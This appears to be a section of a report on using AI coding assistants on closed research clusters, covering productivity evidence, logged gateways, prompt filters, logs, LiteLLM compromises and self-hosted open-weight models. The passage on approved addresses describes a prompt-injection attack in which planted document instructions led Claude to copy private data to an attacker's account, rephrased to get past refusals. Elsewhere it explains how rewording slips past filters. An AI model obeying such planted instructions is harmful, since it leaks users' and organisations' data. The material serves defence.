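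The trial came from METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do. In August 2025, METR began a follow-up with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks (METR, 2026). This time, AI cut the time per task by an estimated 18% for the ten developers who had returned from the first trial and by 4% for the 47 new ones, though both results are compatible with no effect.

METR considers the new data unreliable, mainly because some developers and tasks are missing from it. Some developers refused to take part because they would have had to do half their tasks without AI. Pay had also dropped from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% of developers said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, and one admitted avoiding jobs that would take two hours with AI and 20 without. Others ran several agents at once and found it hard to say how long any one task had taken. The true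 gain is therefore probably larger than measured. METR is changing the design, and its options include shorter and better-paid experiments, fixed tasks, and assigning each developer, rather than each task, to work with or without AI.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* estimates a speedup of 6% across the whole sample, and between 5% and 25% depending on the task and the developer.

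### What AI companies report

AI generated 75% of Google's new code in April 2026, up from 25% in 2024, according to Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company's new code is AI-generated* (2026). Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, and that the typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024.

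Staff estimates have risen too. In August 2025, the 132 engineers and researchers surveyed by Anthropic (2025) reported an average productivity gain of 50%. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much as they would without AI.

None of these numbers is a good measure of how much a ban would slow research. A team whose AI writes 80% of its code does not work five times as fast, because people still have to decide what to build and check the result. AI code can also be longer than human code that does the same job. In the 2025 trial, developers with AI wrote 47% more lines per hour of forecast work but took longer to finish than those without it, so counting lines would have shown a gain. Some of the extra code also has little value. Staff in Anthropic's 2025 survey said that 27% of the work they did with Claude would not have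 happened otherwise, and their examples included optional tools such as interactive dashboards.

Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving a personal view, tried to convert Anthropic's figure of an eightfold increase in code into research output. In the simplest version, output is multiplied by *M*^β, where *M* is the factor by which code increased and β is the share of a researcher's time spent coding before AI. With *M* = 8 and β = 0.5, a researcher produces about 2.8 times as much research. The multiplier falls to between 1.8 and 2.1 if AI code is 1.83 times as wordy as human code and AI helps more with unimportant code. Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5.

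Self-reports are also unreliable because people tend to report how much faster they work, not how much more valuable their work is. In early 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers about both. The median respondent claimed to work three times as fast, but put the increase in the value of their work at only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on how the question was worded. Someone who builds a dashboard in an hour instead of a week has saved a lot of time, but the dashboard may not matter.

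Even the value figures may be too high. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group. METR also looked closely at the claims of seven people who had reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. It could see public results for two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. Still, 1.4 to 2 times is a more sensible starting point for most teams than 4 or 8 times.

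### Evidence from machine-learning research

The case closest to daily work on a training cluster comes from Anthropic, where a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude some text about the problem and access to the cluster. Claude tested one setting at a time until it found the debugging flag that caused the crashes, then confirmed a fix. It took about two hours, while Anthropic would normally expect two or three days. This is a single success chosen by the company that sells the model. Because the lab was using its own model, the case is evidence for having an assistant on the cluster, but not for having an outside one.

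Anthropic also gives each new model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run faster. Claude Opus 4 achieved a speedup of about 3x in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview achieved about 52x in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4x. Anthropic warns against reading these results as real training speedups, because they depend heavily on how inefficient the starting code is.

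Agents do well on such tasks because the goal is fixed and the computer can score every attempt. They are weaker at choosing what to do next. Anthropic took 127 moments from real research sessions where the researcher had made a good decision, and asked its models to suggest a next step. A separate Claude judged the model's suggestion better than the researcher's decision about 20% of the time.

Faster coding also speeds up research less when experiments have to wait for GPUs, as the agent's did on the shared Slurm cluster described earlier. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) models progress as proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. In this model, an assistant that doubles what researchers can do makes progress only about 1.46 times as fast if the number of GPUs stays the same.

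*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises the broadest evidence, an 11-week study of Anthropic published in November 2026. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, and tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI. The pace estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other labs' models. Tadepalli argues that Anthropic would also have bought more computing power to keep its faster researchers supplied, which would reduce AI's share to less than half.

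On a simple reading of these figures, removing the AI would cut Anthropic's current pace by 40% if METR is right about the share, and by less than 25% if Tadepalli is right. Outsiders can't check much of this. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

A smaller group on a closed cluster would probably gain less from an assistant than Anthropic does. It is likely to have fewer GPUs for each researcher, so its researchers spend more of their time waiting, and it has no team building the assistant around its own systems. But even without the web, an agent can read logs, compare configuration files and test settings, because everything it needs is already on the cluster.

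### An in-house assistant or the best outside one

Google is the most useful comparison because it bars most of its staff from rival tools but gives them its own. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI* reports that Google's engineers use Gemini models for AI-generated code, so an in-house assistant can do a large share of a company's coding.

Many users of Google's in-house AI tools would prefer something else. Android Authority's *Skeptical of AI-coded software?* (2026), citing The Information, reports that DeepMind engineers believe the latest Claude Code models are better than comparable Gemini models. A former employee told Bloomberg that engineers who try the in-house tools often run into capacity limits because of competition for computing power. In 404 Media's *Google Employees Internally Share Memes About How Its AI Sucks*, staff complain that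 the AI makes their jobs harder.

An in-house tool may also serve some teams poorly. A Chrome engineer who took part in METR's first trial found that Google built its internal assistants for its main private codebase first, while Chrome's code is kept elsewhere. A research group with unusual code could have the same problem. But Google's internal models trained on its own code might work better with the company's systems than any outside model could.

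These complaints can't be converted into a percentage, but METR's survey allows a rough guess at how much output a team loses by using tools that are a year out of date. Respondents estimated that with AI they produced 1.3 times their unaided output in March 2025 and 2 times in March 2026. By those estimates, a team whose in-house model performed like the tools of a year earlier would produce 1.3 / 2, or 65%, of what it could with the best current model. The true gap is probably smaller, because respondents were relying on memory and had become better at using the tools. An organisation with no strong model of its own would have to host an open-weight one, so its gap would depend on how good open-weight models are.

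### Working on an isolated network

People wrote software on closed networks long before coding assistants existed. One developer who spent about six years on an air-gapped network (one with no outside connection) and served in the Israeli military has urged AI labs to work the same way. The developer says this is annoying but doable, and that an organisation can do a lot to make it more comfortable.

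The developer's main advice is to start early. Suppose a lab moves its engineering onto a closed network and finds that nobody can work from home. If there is no emergency, it can allow home working while it tries out a second secure office closer to where people live. A lab that waits until security is critical will end home working, because its security staff will have too many other problems.

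Others replied that isolation hurts productivity more as AI tools improve, and that a lab would need a separate deal and more infrastructure for each outside product it wanted to run inside. The developer agreed that productivity would suffer but still thought isolation was worthwhile. This experience shows that capable people can work this way for years, but AI researchers, unlike soldiers, can resign to join a competitor.

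The reported threats at DeepMind suggest that some engineers might leave if they lost an outside assistant. Those engineers would have lost Claude but presumably kept Gemini, so they were objecting to a worse assistant, not to having none. Threatening to leave is also much easier than leaving. METR's difficulty recruiting developers is firmer evidence, because those who declined gave up paid work to avoid doing half their tasks without AI. In METR's survey, the median respondent also said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for a month, though METR considers that answer weak evidence.

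A ban that covers only the cluster should be easier to accept, since researchers could still use an assistant on other machines for public code and general questions.

### The cost for a team of 50

Suppose 50 researchers do all their work on a closed cluster and currently use a good outside assistant. If a ban reduces their output by a share *L*, the team loses 50 × *L* researcher-years of work a year. The table shows this loss for several of the estimates above. METR's trials measured only coding, so the table assumes that coding is half the job and halves those results. For the other estimates, it converts a *v*-fold gain to a loss of 1 − 1/*v*. The last column assumes that an in-house model recovers 80% of what the team would lose.

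| Basis of the estimate | Output lost with no assistant | Yearly cost of a full ban (researcher-years) | Yearly cost with an in-house model (researcher-years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR follow-up, new developers (4% less time) | 2% | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| METR follow-up, returning developers (18% less time) | 9% | 4.5 | 0.9 |
| METR survey, lower figure (1.4 times) | 29% | 14.3 | 2.9 |
| METR survey, upper figure (2 times) | 50% | 25.0 | 5.0 |
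| Kwa's estimate for Anthropic (2.5 times) | 60% | 30.0 | 6.0 |

The first row's estimate is probably too low for late 2026 because some tasks were missing from the trial, and the last row describes a lab with exceptional tools. The third row seems a reasonable guess for an ordinary research team. If GPUs are scarce, the team's progress falls by less than its output. A 29% loss of labour slows progress by about 17% under Tadepalli's formula.

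Whether a ban is worthwhile depends on what it protects. Suppose the team has an unpublished method that took 20 researcher-years to develop, and a leak would destroy all its value. In the third row, a full ban is justified only if it lowers the yearly chance of a leak by at least 14.3 / 20, or 71 percentage points. Few security measures could do that. With the in-house model, the threshold is about 14 points, which is still high for one measure but could be realistic for a team that sends its most valuable code to a direct competitor every day.

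The example leaves out three things. A team whose method is stolen can still use it, so the real loss would usually be smaller and the thresholds higher. The theft of dangerous weights could also harm many people outside the organisation, which researcher-years don't measure and which would justify a much larger loss of research time. Finally, the ban could take up more research time by causing people to leave. If it drove away two people and each took six months to replace, the team would lose another researcher-year.

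An in-house model also needs people to run it. If that takes two engineers, and the model again recovers 80% of the loss, it saves more staff time than it uses when 50 × *L* × 0.8 is greater than 2, which means a loss of more than 5%. Every row except the first meets this condition, before counting the cost of the hardware. The result depends heavily on the 80% figure. A model that performed like the tools of a year earlier would recover only about 30% of the loss on the survey's upper figures, and the remaining yearly loss in the fourth row would be 17.5 researcher-years instead of 5.

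## What does a logged gateway protect, and what gets past it?

A team that uses an outside model through a gateway keeps the model's full abilities, so it avoids most of the slowdown a ban would cause. However, the team's code still leaves the cluster. A gateway gives the organisation good control over who uses a model, which model they use and whose account it runs under, but much weaker control over what the text they send reveals.

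### The path of a request

Suppose the cluster in the debugging example has a gateway, and the agent has just read the end of the log.

1. The client sends the log text to an internal address, the only model address it can reach. The request carries a token from the researcher's sign-in.
2. The gateway checks the token and finds out which groups the researcher belongs to.
3. It checks that the group may use the requested model and has budget left. It may also scan the text for secrets.
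4. It replaces the researcher's token with the organisation's own credential and forwards the request.
5. The provider's reply returns by the same route. The gateway records the exchange and passes the reply to the client, which runs the next command.

Anthropic released a gateway in June 2026, according to its *Introducing the Claude apps gateway for Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud* (2026). Before that, a company that ran Claude Code through either cloud had to create a cloud credential for each developer. With the gateway, developers sign in with their work account and receive a token that lasts an hour by default. They can also sign in on a cluster's login machine, because they can approve the sign-in from a browser on a laptop.

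NVIDIA's NemoClaw applies the same design to an agent in a sandbox, a confined environment for running programs. NVIDIA's *What's the safest way to give an AI coding agent access to* (2026) explains that the agent has only an internal address for the model and never holds the provider's key. The sandbox blocks outgoing traffic by default, and the provider's public address is not on the standard allowlist.

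Anthropic warns that its gateway does not block other routes, so a developer with a personal key can still call the provider directly unless the network prevents it. A cluster that already blocks outbound traffic can allow only the gateway to reach the provider's address.

The gateway is also one more service that can fail. If Claude Code can't reach it at startup, a signed-in session shuts down after about ten seconds. For six days in July 2026, an error in LiteLLM, a widely used open-source gateway, stopped Claude Code from reusing text that Amazon's cloud had already processed. According to LiteLLM, daily spending doubled or tripled for the teams that reported the problem.

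### Keys, accounts and projects

If the provider's key is kept on the gateway, a thief who breaks into a researcher's machine won't find it there. *Caught in the Hook* (Donenfeld and Vanunu, 2026) describes flaws in Claude Code that let a malicious project steal a developer's Anthropic key when the developer opened the project. Behind a gateway, the same attack would get only a short-lived token for an address inside the organisation's network. However, the administrator can't cancel a single stolen token early, because Anthropic's gateway can't revoke individual sessions.

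On Amazon's cloud, the gateway itself doesn't need a stored key because it can use a role that Amazon assigns to its container (InfoQ, 2026).

Unattended pipelines can't use Anthropic's gateway because a person must approve each sign-in. Anthropic tells customers to connect these pipelines directly to the provider instead. On a research cluster, this would put a provider credential back on an ordinary machine and let the job's requests bypass the gateway's checks. Other gateways issue their own keys that automated jobs can use, but these may last much longer than an hour, which would make them more useful to a thief.

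Anthropic's gateway can give each group of users its own list of models and its own provider, but it can't easily set permissions by project. Its token identifies a person, but not the project folder or the program that sent the request. If a researcher works on both an open-source tool and a secret training method, the gateway can't determine which one a request concerns. A more reliable approach is to give each project its own machines, so that the gateway can serve only the network addresses of projects that may use an outside model.

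The gateway can easily enforce a list of approved models by refusing requests for any others. An organisation that insists on zero data retention can also leave out any model that isn't available to it on those terms.

A retention agreement protects only requests made under the organisation's account. Anthropic notes that if an administrator gives Claude Code the address of another company's gateway but no gateway credential, a researcher's saved personal login stays active. The requests still pass through the gateway, but may reach Anthropic under the personal account's terms. Anthropic's own gateway avoids this by ignoring other Claude logins while the researcher is signed in. With other gateways, the administrator has to supply a credential, and can also configure Claude Code to refuse any other destination.

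A gateway can also limit how much people use the model. Anthropic's gateway can cap daily, weekly and monthly spending for a user, a group or the whole organisation. By default, it stops enforcing the caps if it loses contact with its database, but an administrator can set it to refuse requests instead.

A cap has to leave room for normal work, and agents send a lot of text. The session of 200 requests described earlier sends 20 million tokens, as much as 100 full contexts. If the cap allows a researcher five such sessions a day, or 500 full contexts, sending the weights of a model with 10 billion parameters would take 25 days, and a model with a trillion parameters would take almost seven years. A training recipe that fits in half a context would use a thousandth of one day's allowance.

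### Why an approved address is not enough

Some organisations may prefer to add the provider's web address to the allowlist and let each client connect directly, without a gateway. In October 2025 the security researcher Johann Rehberger showed why this is risky.

Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate* describes Rehberger's attack on the tool that lets Claude run code in a sandbox. By default, the sandbox could reach only a short list of approved addresses, which were meant for installing software and included Anthropic's API. Any customer can store files through that API, and the key sent with an upload determines whose account receives the file. Rehberger planted instructions in a document, and when a user asked Claude to analyse it, Claude copied the user's private data to Rehberger's account. A filter that checks only addresses allows this upload because it goes to an approved address.

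The attack worked the first time, but Claude refused later attempts until Rehberger made the instructions look harmless. Each upload could carry up to 30 megabytes, about 37 times as much as a full context of 200,000 tokens. The weights of a 10-billion-parameter model would fit in 334 uploads. An attacker who managed to direct an agent on a cluster could therefore use an approved address to steal a small model as well as code.

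Anthropic closed Rehberger's report within an hour as out of scope. Five days later, it confirmed that such flaws were in scope and blamed an error in its process. The weakness persisted, and in January 2026 the security company PromptArmor demonstrated it in Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work, two days after Cowork's release. Willison noted in *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* (2026) that the allowlist was supposed to protect users from this kind of theft.

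The remedy is to allow only requests from the organisation's own account, using a feature called Tenant Restrictions. The organisation's proxy, a server that relays its outgoing traffic, adds a list of permitted account IDs to every request, and Anthropic refuses requests from any other account. The check covers API keys as well as ordinary logins. The proxy has to decrypt the traffic to add the list, and Anthropic advises customers to overwrite any list already in the request. Otherwise a program on the cluster might be able to supply its own.

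OpenAI has a similar control that limits which ChatGPT workspaces people can log in to from a company's network. Its description concerns ChatGPT accounts, so a group using OpenAI's API should ask whether the control also covers API keys.

These controls work only on traffic that passes through the customer's proxy. Rehberger's attack ran in the sandbox of Claude's own code tool, so the better fix was his proposal to Anthropic to let the sandbox contact only the logged-in user's account. A coding agent on a cluster runs its commands on the organisation's machines, where the proxy can intercept the traffic they send.

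A gateway gives the same protection if it discards any key the client sends and always adds the organisation's own. An attacker's upload would then go to the organisation's account, if the gateway accepted uploads at all. A gateway that forwards the client's own login does not give this protection.

Other approved addresses need the same scrutiny. The Nx malware sent its stolen data to GitHub, which a research group may well have on its allowlist. Rehberger suspected that more of the sandbox's approved sites could also be used to take data out.

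### Private cloud endpoints

The large cloud companies let customers reach a model without opening any public address. They do this with a private endpoint, an address inside the customer's own virtual network that leads to a particular cloud service. Amazon's version is called PrivateLink, Microsoft's is Private Link, and Google's is Private Service Connect. All three companies host Claude, and Anthropic's gateway can forward requests to any of them. If it forwards requests only to these clouds, the gateway itself sends nothing to Anthropic.

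As with the level-4 rule, this arrangement makes more sense for a lab that already rents its cluster from the same cloud company than for one that owns its machines.

The researcher's client may still try to contact Anthropic without using the gateway. Besides the website checks described earlier, Claude Code looks for new versions and downloads a catalogue of plugins. An administrator should turn these connections off as well.

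A private endpoint alone doesn't stop an attacker from using their own account. On Amazon's cloud, for example, an endpoint's default policy lets anyone with a valid Amazon credential, including an outsider, use the service behind it. The organisation has to restrict the policy to its own accounts.

### Filters on prompts

A gateway can inspect text because it receives each request in readable form. The simplest filter looks for patterns, such as the fixed length and standard opening that many access keys have. It finds those keys reliably, but a database password that somebody made up has no standard form to match. A second filter looks for labels, such as "restricted", that the organisation has put in its files. A third compares the request with fingerprints of protected files, which are stored codes for short stretches of their text, so it can recognise part of a file even if the label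 is missing.

None of these filters depends on the meaning of the text. If someone renames the variables in a piece of code or explains it in new words, the patterns and fingerprints no longer match.

False alarms are a particular problem with code. Anthropic tells customers to exempt Claude Code's requests from the content rules of ordinary web firewalls, because source code and its tags resemble an attack on a website. Short test messages get through such a firewall but real coding sessions fail, so a group that tests a filter on a few sample prompts could easily miss the problem.

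Even a small error rate produces many false alarms when agents send so much text. Suppose a group's agents send 10,000 new files and command outputs through the gateway each day, and 20 of these contain a secret. A filter that catches 95% of secrets and wrongly flags 1% of harmless text would raise 19 correct alarms and about 100 false ones, so only about one alarm in six would be real. If it wrongly flagged 0.1% instead, it would raise about 10 false alarms, and about two thirds of all alarms would be real. These rates are invented, and actual rates depend heavily on the group's own files. A security team can measure them by planting dummy keys and labelled files in test sessions, and by running the filter on a week of ordinary traffic before letting it block anything.

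A false alarm is also more disruptive in an agent's session than in a single chat message. The client resends the conversation in every round, so a harmless line that triggers the filter once will trigger it again in each later request until someone removes it. The gateway could delete the line and forward the rest, but Anthropic asks gateways to leave the request body unchanged because some Claude Code features depend on it.

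### One request with three secrets

Suppose a researcher asks the agent for a short report on why the latest run of Heron, the project in the invented log, did better than the one before. By the time the client asks the model for a draft, the conversation contains three things that should stay on the cluster. The first is a key to Amazon cloud storage that the agent came across in a settings file, and the second is a data file with "HERON RESTRICTED" on its first line. The third is the researcher's own explanation: "In each pass we drop the maths problems the model already gets right every time, and we reward only the last line of the answer."

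| Item | How the gateway checks for it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Storage key | Compares the text with known key formats | Caught |
| Marked file | Looks for the label or a matching fingerprint | Caught if the agent read the first line, or if the gateway has fingerprints of the file |
| Training recipe in new words | Finds no key format, label or matching text | Missed |

The second result is less certain than it seems, because agents often read only part of a long file and the label is on the first line. If the agent opened the file at line 200, a filter that looks only for labels would let the contents through.

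The gateway blocks this request because of the key. The researcher removes the key and the marked file, starts a new session and types the same explanation again. The gateway lets this request through, and the provider receives the central idea of the training method in about 30 tokens.

A language model could do better as a filter, because it can recognise an idea in different words. It would have to run inside the organisation, or the check itself would send the secret out. It would also need a description of every method it had to protect, which would make its instructions a valuable target. An attacker could also plant text meant to mislead it, as with any other model.

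Even a filter that makes no mistakes would block nearly all the useful requests on a project with a secret training method, because anyone who wants help with the method has to show the assistant its code. This would amount to banning the assistant on that project. NVIDIA's *What Is the Best Tool for Ensuring an AI Coding Agent Cannot* (2026) treats any request to a cloud model as a possible leak of source code, so it recommends running a model on the organisation's own hardware. NVIDIA sells hardware for running models, but the point is sound. Filters are most useful on projects where secrets are rare and get into a request by accident.

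### What the prompt log contains

After an incident, a log helps investigators find out what leaked. Claude Code includes a session ID in its requests, so a security team can reconstruct an agent's whole task from the gateway's records. If an outsider obtains a researcher's key, the log can show whether the agent ever sent it to the provider.

The same log gathers text from every project in one place. Suppose 50 researchers each run three sessions a day like the one described earlier, which sent 80 megabytes in all but only 0.8 megabytes of distinct text. A log of every request would grow by 12 gigabytes a day. With repeated text removed, it would grow by 120 megabytes a day, or 3.6 gigabytes a month. A thief who copied the log would get code, settings and results from the whole organisation without searching any project folders. The log may also outlast the provider's copy, so a zero data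 retention agreement does little good if the organisation keeps the same text for years and then leaks it.

Logs can also collect secrets that were never part of a prompt. In an incident report dated 18 March 2026, LiteLLM described a fault in how it recorded the results of custom security filters. If a filter returned the full request, the log could include the request's API key in plain text. Administrators with access to spending records and anyone with access to the organisation's monitoring system could then read the key.

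Anthropic's gateway stores no prompts or replies. It records who signed in, which provider handled each request and whether the request succeeded. When a filter blocks something, the gateway records which filter, but not the matching text. This leaves much less to steal, but after an incident the organisation would know only who had used the model, not what they had sent. Claude Code's copy of the session on the researcher's machine might show what was sent, unless an intruder had deleted it.

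An organisation that wants to log the full text should strip credentials first and store repeated text only once. It should keep the log on a separate server, encrypt each project's records with a different key and delete them after a fixed period. Anyone who can read the log needs at least as much vetting as those who can read the most secret project in it.

### The LiteLLM compromises

A gateway is an attractive target because it handles everyone's requests and holds the keys to pay for them. An attacker who controls it can read prompts from every project. The attacker can also alter replies, as some routers tested by Liu and colleagues did, and so make agents run commands on researchers' machines. With Anthropic's gateway, the attacker could try to push new settings to every connected client, including ones that run commands. Claude Code asks the user to approve such settings, but Anthropic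 warns that this does not replace securing the server.

In 2026 attackers compromised LiteLLM twice. The first time, on 24 March, they uploaded two malicious versions of its software to PyPI, the main registry for Python packages. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the code in these versions collected cloud credentials, login keys, database passwords and other secrets, and sent them to a web address that only looked like LiteLLM's. The company suspected the attackers got in through Trivy, a security scanner in its release system.

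Dholakia and Jaff (2026) report in *Security Townhall Updates* that PyPI quarantined the malicious LiteLLM versions after about 40 minutes, although Willison (2026), in *Malicious litellm_init.pth in litellm 1.82.8*, put the window at "just a few hours". According to an automatically generated summary in the OECD's *LiteLLM AI Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Organizations Worldwide* (2026), the attack affected more than 2,500 organisations, but this figure should be treated with some caution. People who ran LiteLLM's official container image, which packages the gateway with everything it needs, were safe because the image pinned its components to specific versions.

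The second attack got through LiteLLM's official release system, so the container images were no longer safe. Jensen and Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, trace it to May, when someone at the company mistakenly published a file containing the master key to an internal tool for running AI agents. Staff removed the file, but nobody revoked the key. On 10 October an attacker used the key to enter the tool, which held a GitHub token belonging to the owner of the company's account. With the owner's access, the attacker collected the tokens of two engineers.

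LiteLLM normally required approval from a special account on a physical device in its office before publishing a release. A few days before the attack, it relaxed this rule to speed up bug fixes, letting any two engineers publish a release. The attacker used two stolen identities, one to start a malicious release and the other to approve it. It went out at 11:40 UTC on 21 October. PyPI froze it at 13:23, and LiteLLM removed the last container images at 14:20.

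The October malware specifically targeted gateways. *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that it copied the providers' keys from LiteLLM's database. It also requested the temporary cloud credentials of the machine it ran on, so a gateway that used a cloud role instead of a stored key was still exposed.

Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, cites an estimate by the security company Wiz of about 49,000 downloads. Within about four and a half hours of the release, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon credentials to see which AI models they gave access to. Wiz thought this resembled a common fraud in which criminals run models at the victim's expense. By 26 October no organisation had publicly confirmed a breach. The published accounts describe stolen credentials and do not mention stolen prompts,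 but code running on a gateway could have read prompts too.

An organisation that pinned LiteLLM to a specific version, and waited a day before adopting a new one, would have avoided both attacks. Checking the signature would not have helped in October, because LiteLLM's own system had signed the malicious release. Waiting also delays security fixes, so a team needs a way to install urgent ones sooner.

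The gateway's outgoing traffic deserves the strictest rules on the network. Both versions of the malware sent stolen data to addresses that no gateway needs. If the gateway could connect only to the model provider, the malware would still have collected the keys but could not have sent them to those addresses. A more careful attacker could send the keys to their own account with the provider, so the restriction to the organisation's account has to cover the gateway as well as the researchers' machines.

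## What does hosting the assistant inside solve, and what does it cost?

A gateway controls the traffic to an outside model, but another company still receives the code. If the model runs on the organisation's own hardware, no outside company receives it. The drawbacks depend mainly on whose model it is. A frontier lab can give its staff one of the best assistants available by serving its own model, but that model's weights may be what the lab is trying to protect. Most other organisations have to download an open-weight model, which needs a lot of hardware and is usually somewhat weaker.

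### What disappears and what remains

With either kind of model, no provider holds a copy of the group's requests, so a provider's retention period and reviewers no longer matter. No rival can read the training code or withdraw the model at short notice. A court could still demand the organisation's own logs.

A lab that uses its own model has no supplier's terms to follow, but an open-weight model comes with a licence. The download page for Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, the strongest open-weight model of late 2026, lists a licence specific to that model. An AI developer would have to check whether the licence limits commercial use or training on the model's outputs.

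Most of the attacks described earlier still work, because few of them depend on where the model runs.

The organisation must also take over the provider's work of patching the server, watching for misuse and protecting the logs. The server holds the text of every active session in memory, so an intruder there could read what the whole organisation is working on.

### Hardware for a large open-weight model

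The Chinese company Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3 in July 2026. *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), from vLLM, a project that makes software for running models, reports that K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and accepts contexts of up to one million tokens. K3 is a mixture-of-experts model with 896 groups of parameters, called experts, and uses only 16 of them for each token. This reduces computation but not memory use, because the next token may need different experts.

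2.8 trillion parameters take up 1.4 terabytes at four bits (half a byte) each. The published files total 1.56 terabytes because the format also stores scaling factors and keeps some parts at higher precision. A user on Moonshot AI's page for K3 posted measurements from two servers, each with eight NVIDIA H200 chips.

| Measurement | Result on 16 H200 chips |
|---|---|
| Total memory | 2,256 GB |
| Weights | about 103 GB on each chip |
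| Room for context, shared by all users | 308,608 tokens |
| Time to start the server | 13 minutes |
| Speed with one request | 16.8 tokens a second |
| Speed with 54 requests at once | 147 tokens a second in total, or 2.7 each |

Coding agents are limited most by the room for context, which would hold only three sessions of 100,000 tokens. The 54 simultaneous requests can have averaged at most 5,700 tokens each, and the core instructions alone take up 4,200 tokens in Anthropic's simulated Claude Code session.

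The server was also slow. A 512-token answer took about 28 seconds on an otherwise idle server, and about a minute with 54 requests running. An agent that needed 200 such answers would wait an hour and a half on the idle server and more than three hours on the busy one, not counting the time to run commands.

NVIDIA's newer Blackwell chips should do much better than H200s. They can process K3's four-bit format directly, whereas H200s have to convert it first. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, a model card copied on Dell's site, lists a server with B300s, which are Blackwell chips with about twice the memory of an H200. If each of eight B300s had 40 GB free for context, the server could hold about 1.5 million tokens, enough for fifteen sessions of 100,000 tokens each.

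Free memory also grows faster than the number of chips, because the chips can share one copy of the weights. Sixteen H200s have about 0.7 terabytes left after loading K3, and 64 could have up to 7.5 terabytes. GMI Cloud, which sells computing power for AI, reports that Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips for production use. GMI Cloud advises most teams to use an API instead, but that would again send the assistant's requests to an outside recipient.

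Sixty-four chips would be 0.4% of Meta's larger research cluster, but could be all the chips a university group has. Renting them at an assumed $3 per chip per hour would cost about $1.7 million a year.

For comparison, K3's successor costs $2 per million input tokens on Moonshot's API (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). If 50 researchers each ran three of the 200-request sessions described earlier on 250 days a year, they would send 750 billion tokens, which would cost $1.5 million at the full price. The real bill would probably be far lower, because repeated text is normally cheaper. For a team of this size, hosting the model inside is therefore hard to justify as a way to save money.

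The hardware bill depends heavily on the precision of the weights. K3.1 Pro has the same number of parameters as K3. Its weights would take 1.4 terabytes at four bits and 5.6 terabytes at sixteen, according to *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* (问舟, 2026), an article on a Chinese technology site. Moonshot's page has an "8-bit" tag, which would mean 2.8 terabytes, although the tag may only describe how the files pack the numbers. A team should check the file sizes before buying hardware.

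A small group could choose a much smaller model. Qwen3.8-27B has 27 billion parameters, so at two bytes each its weights take 54 GB. They fit on a single H200 and leave more than half its memory free.

### How far open-weight models lag in coding

On some coding tests the gap has almost closed. Terminal-Bench 4.0 gives agents tasks to complete through a command line. 问舟's article lists these scores:

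| Model | Weights | Terminal-Bench 4.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Closed | 66.4% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Open | 65.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Closed | 58.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Closed | 57.9% |

The table predates Claude Fable 5.2, which has since taken the lead in general ability.

K3.1 Pro does less well in real use. The Agent Arena ranking scores models on events in users' own sessions, including confirmations that a task is finished, complaints, corrections and failed shell commands. 问舟 reports that after more than 17,500 sessions, K3.1 Pro ranked first among open-weight models but thirteenth overall. All twelve entries above it were therefore closed models, though some may have been the same model at different settings. The ranking covers general work and chat as well as coding.

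Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used a general index to measure how many days open-weight models lag behind closed ones. On 3 December, K3.1 Pro scored 337, which the best public closed model had reached 93 days earlier. Fable 5.2 led with 368. The strongest American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. An organisation that refuses to run Chinese models such as K3.1 Pro therefore lags by about six months instead of three.

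METR's survey figures, 1.3 times unaided output in March 2025 and 2 times a year later, allow a rough estimate of the output lost to such a lag. If that multiple grew at a steady rate, a team whose tools were three months behind would produce 2 × (1.3 / 2)^(1/4), or about 1.8 times its unaided output. It would recover about 80% of the output it would lose with no assistant, which happens to match the assumption in the earlier example of 50 researchers. With a six-month lag, it would recover about 61%.

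The lag grows while the team waits for the next release. K3.1 Pro's weights came out 100 days after K3's, and the model was 64 days behind at that point. Suppose this pattern continues, each security review takes 30 days, and the team uses each model until the next one passes review. Its assistant would then be between 94 and 194 days behind, and the average recovery would be closer to 70%.

Smaller models can also score well. Morph's *Best Open-Source Coding Models in 2026* (2026) gives DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which uses far fewer parameters per token than K3, 90.6 on the older Terminal-Bench 2.1, compared with the 88.3 NVIDIA lists for K3. Morph also reports that Qwen3.8-27B, the model that fits on one chip, scored 61.7% on SWE-bench Pro, which tests models on problems in real codebases. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, August 2026) concluded that K3 and another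 open-weight model, GLM 5.3, could do many of the coding tasks that had made Anthropic's models profitable.

These scores may not carry over to a research cluster. The client alone can change a model's coding score by 10 to 26 points, according to GMI Cloud. Private code also seems to be hard for every model. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) set ten tasks in codebases licensed from companies, and the top entry, Fable 5.1 running in Claude Code, solved 38.8%. A team could learn more by giving an open-weight model and an external one the same twenty tasks from an old project that is no longer secret.

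### Tampered weights and updates

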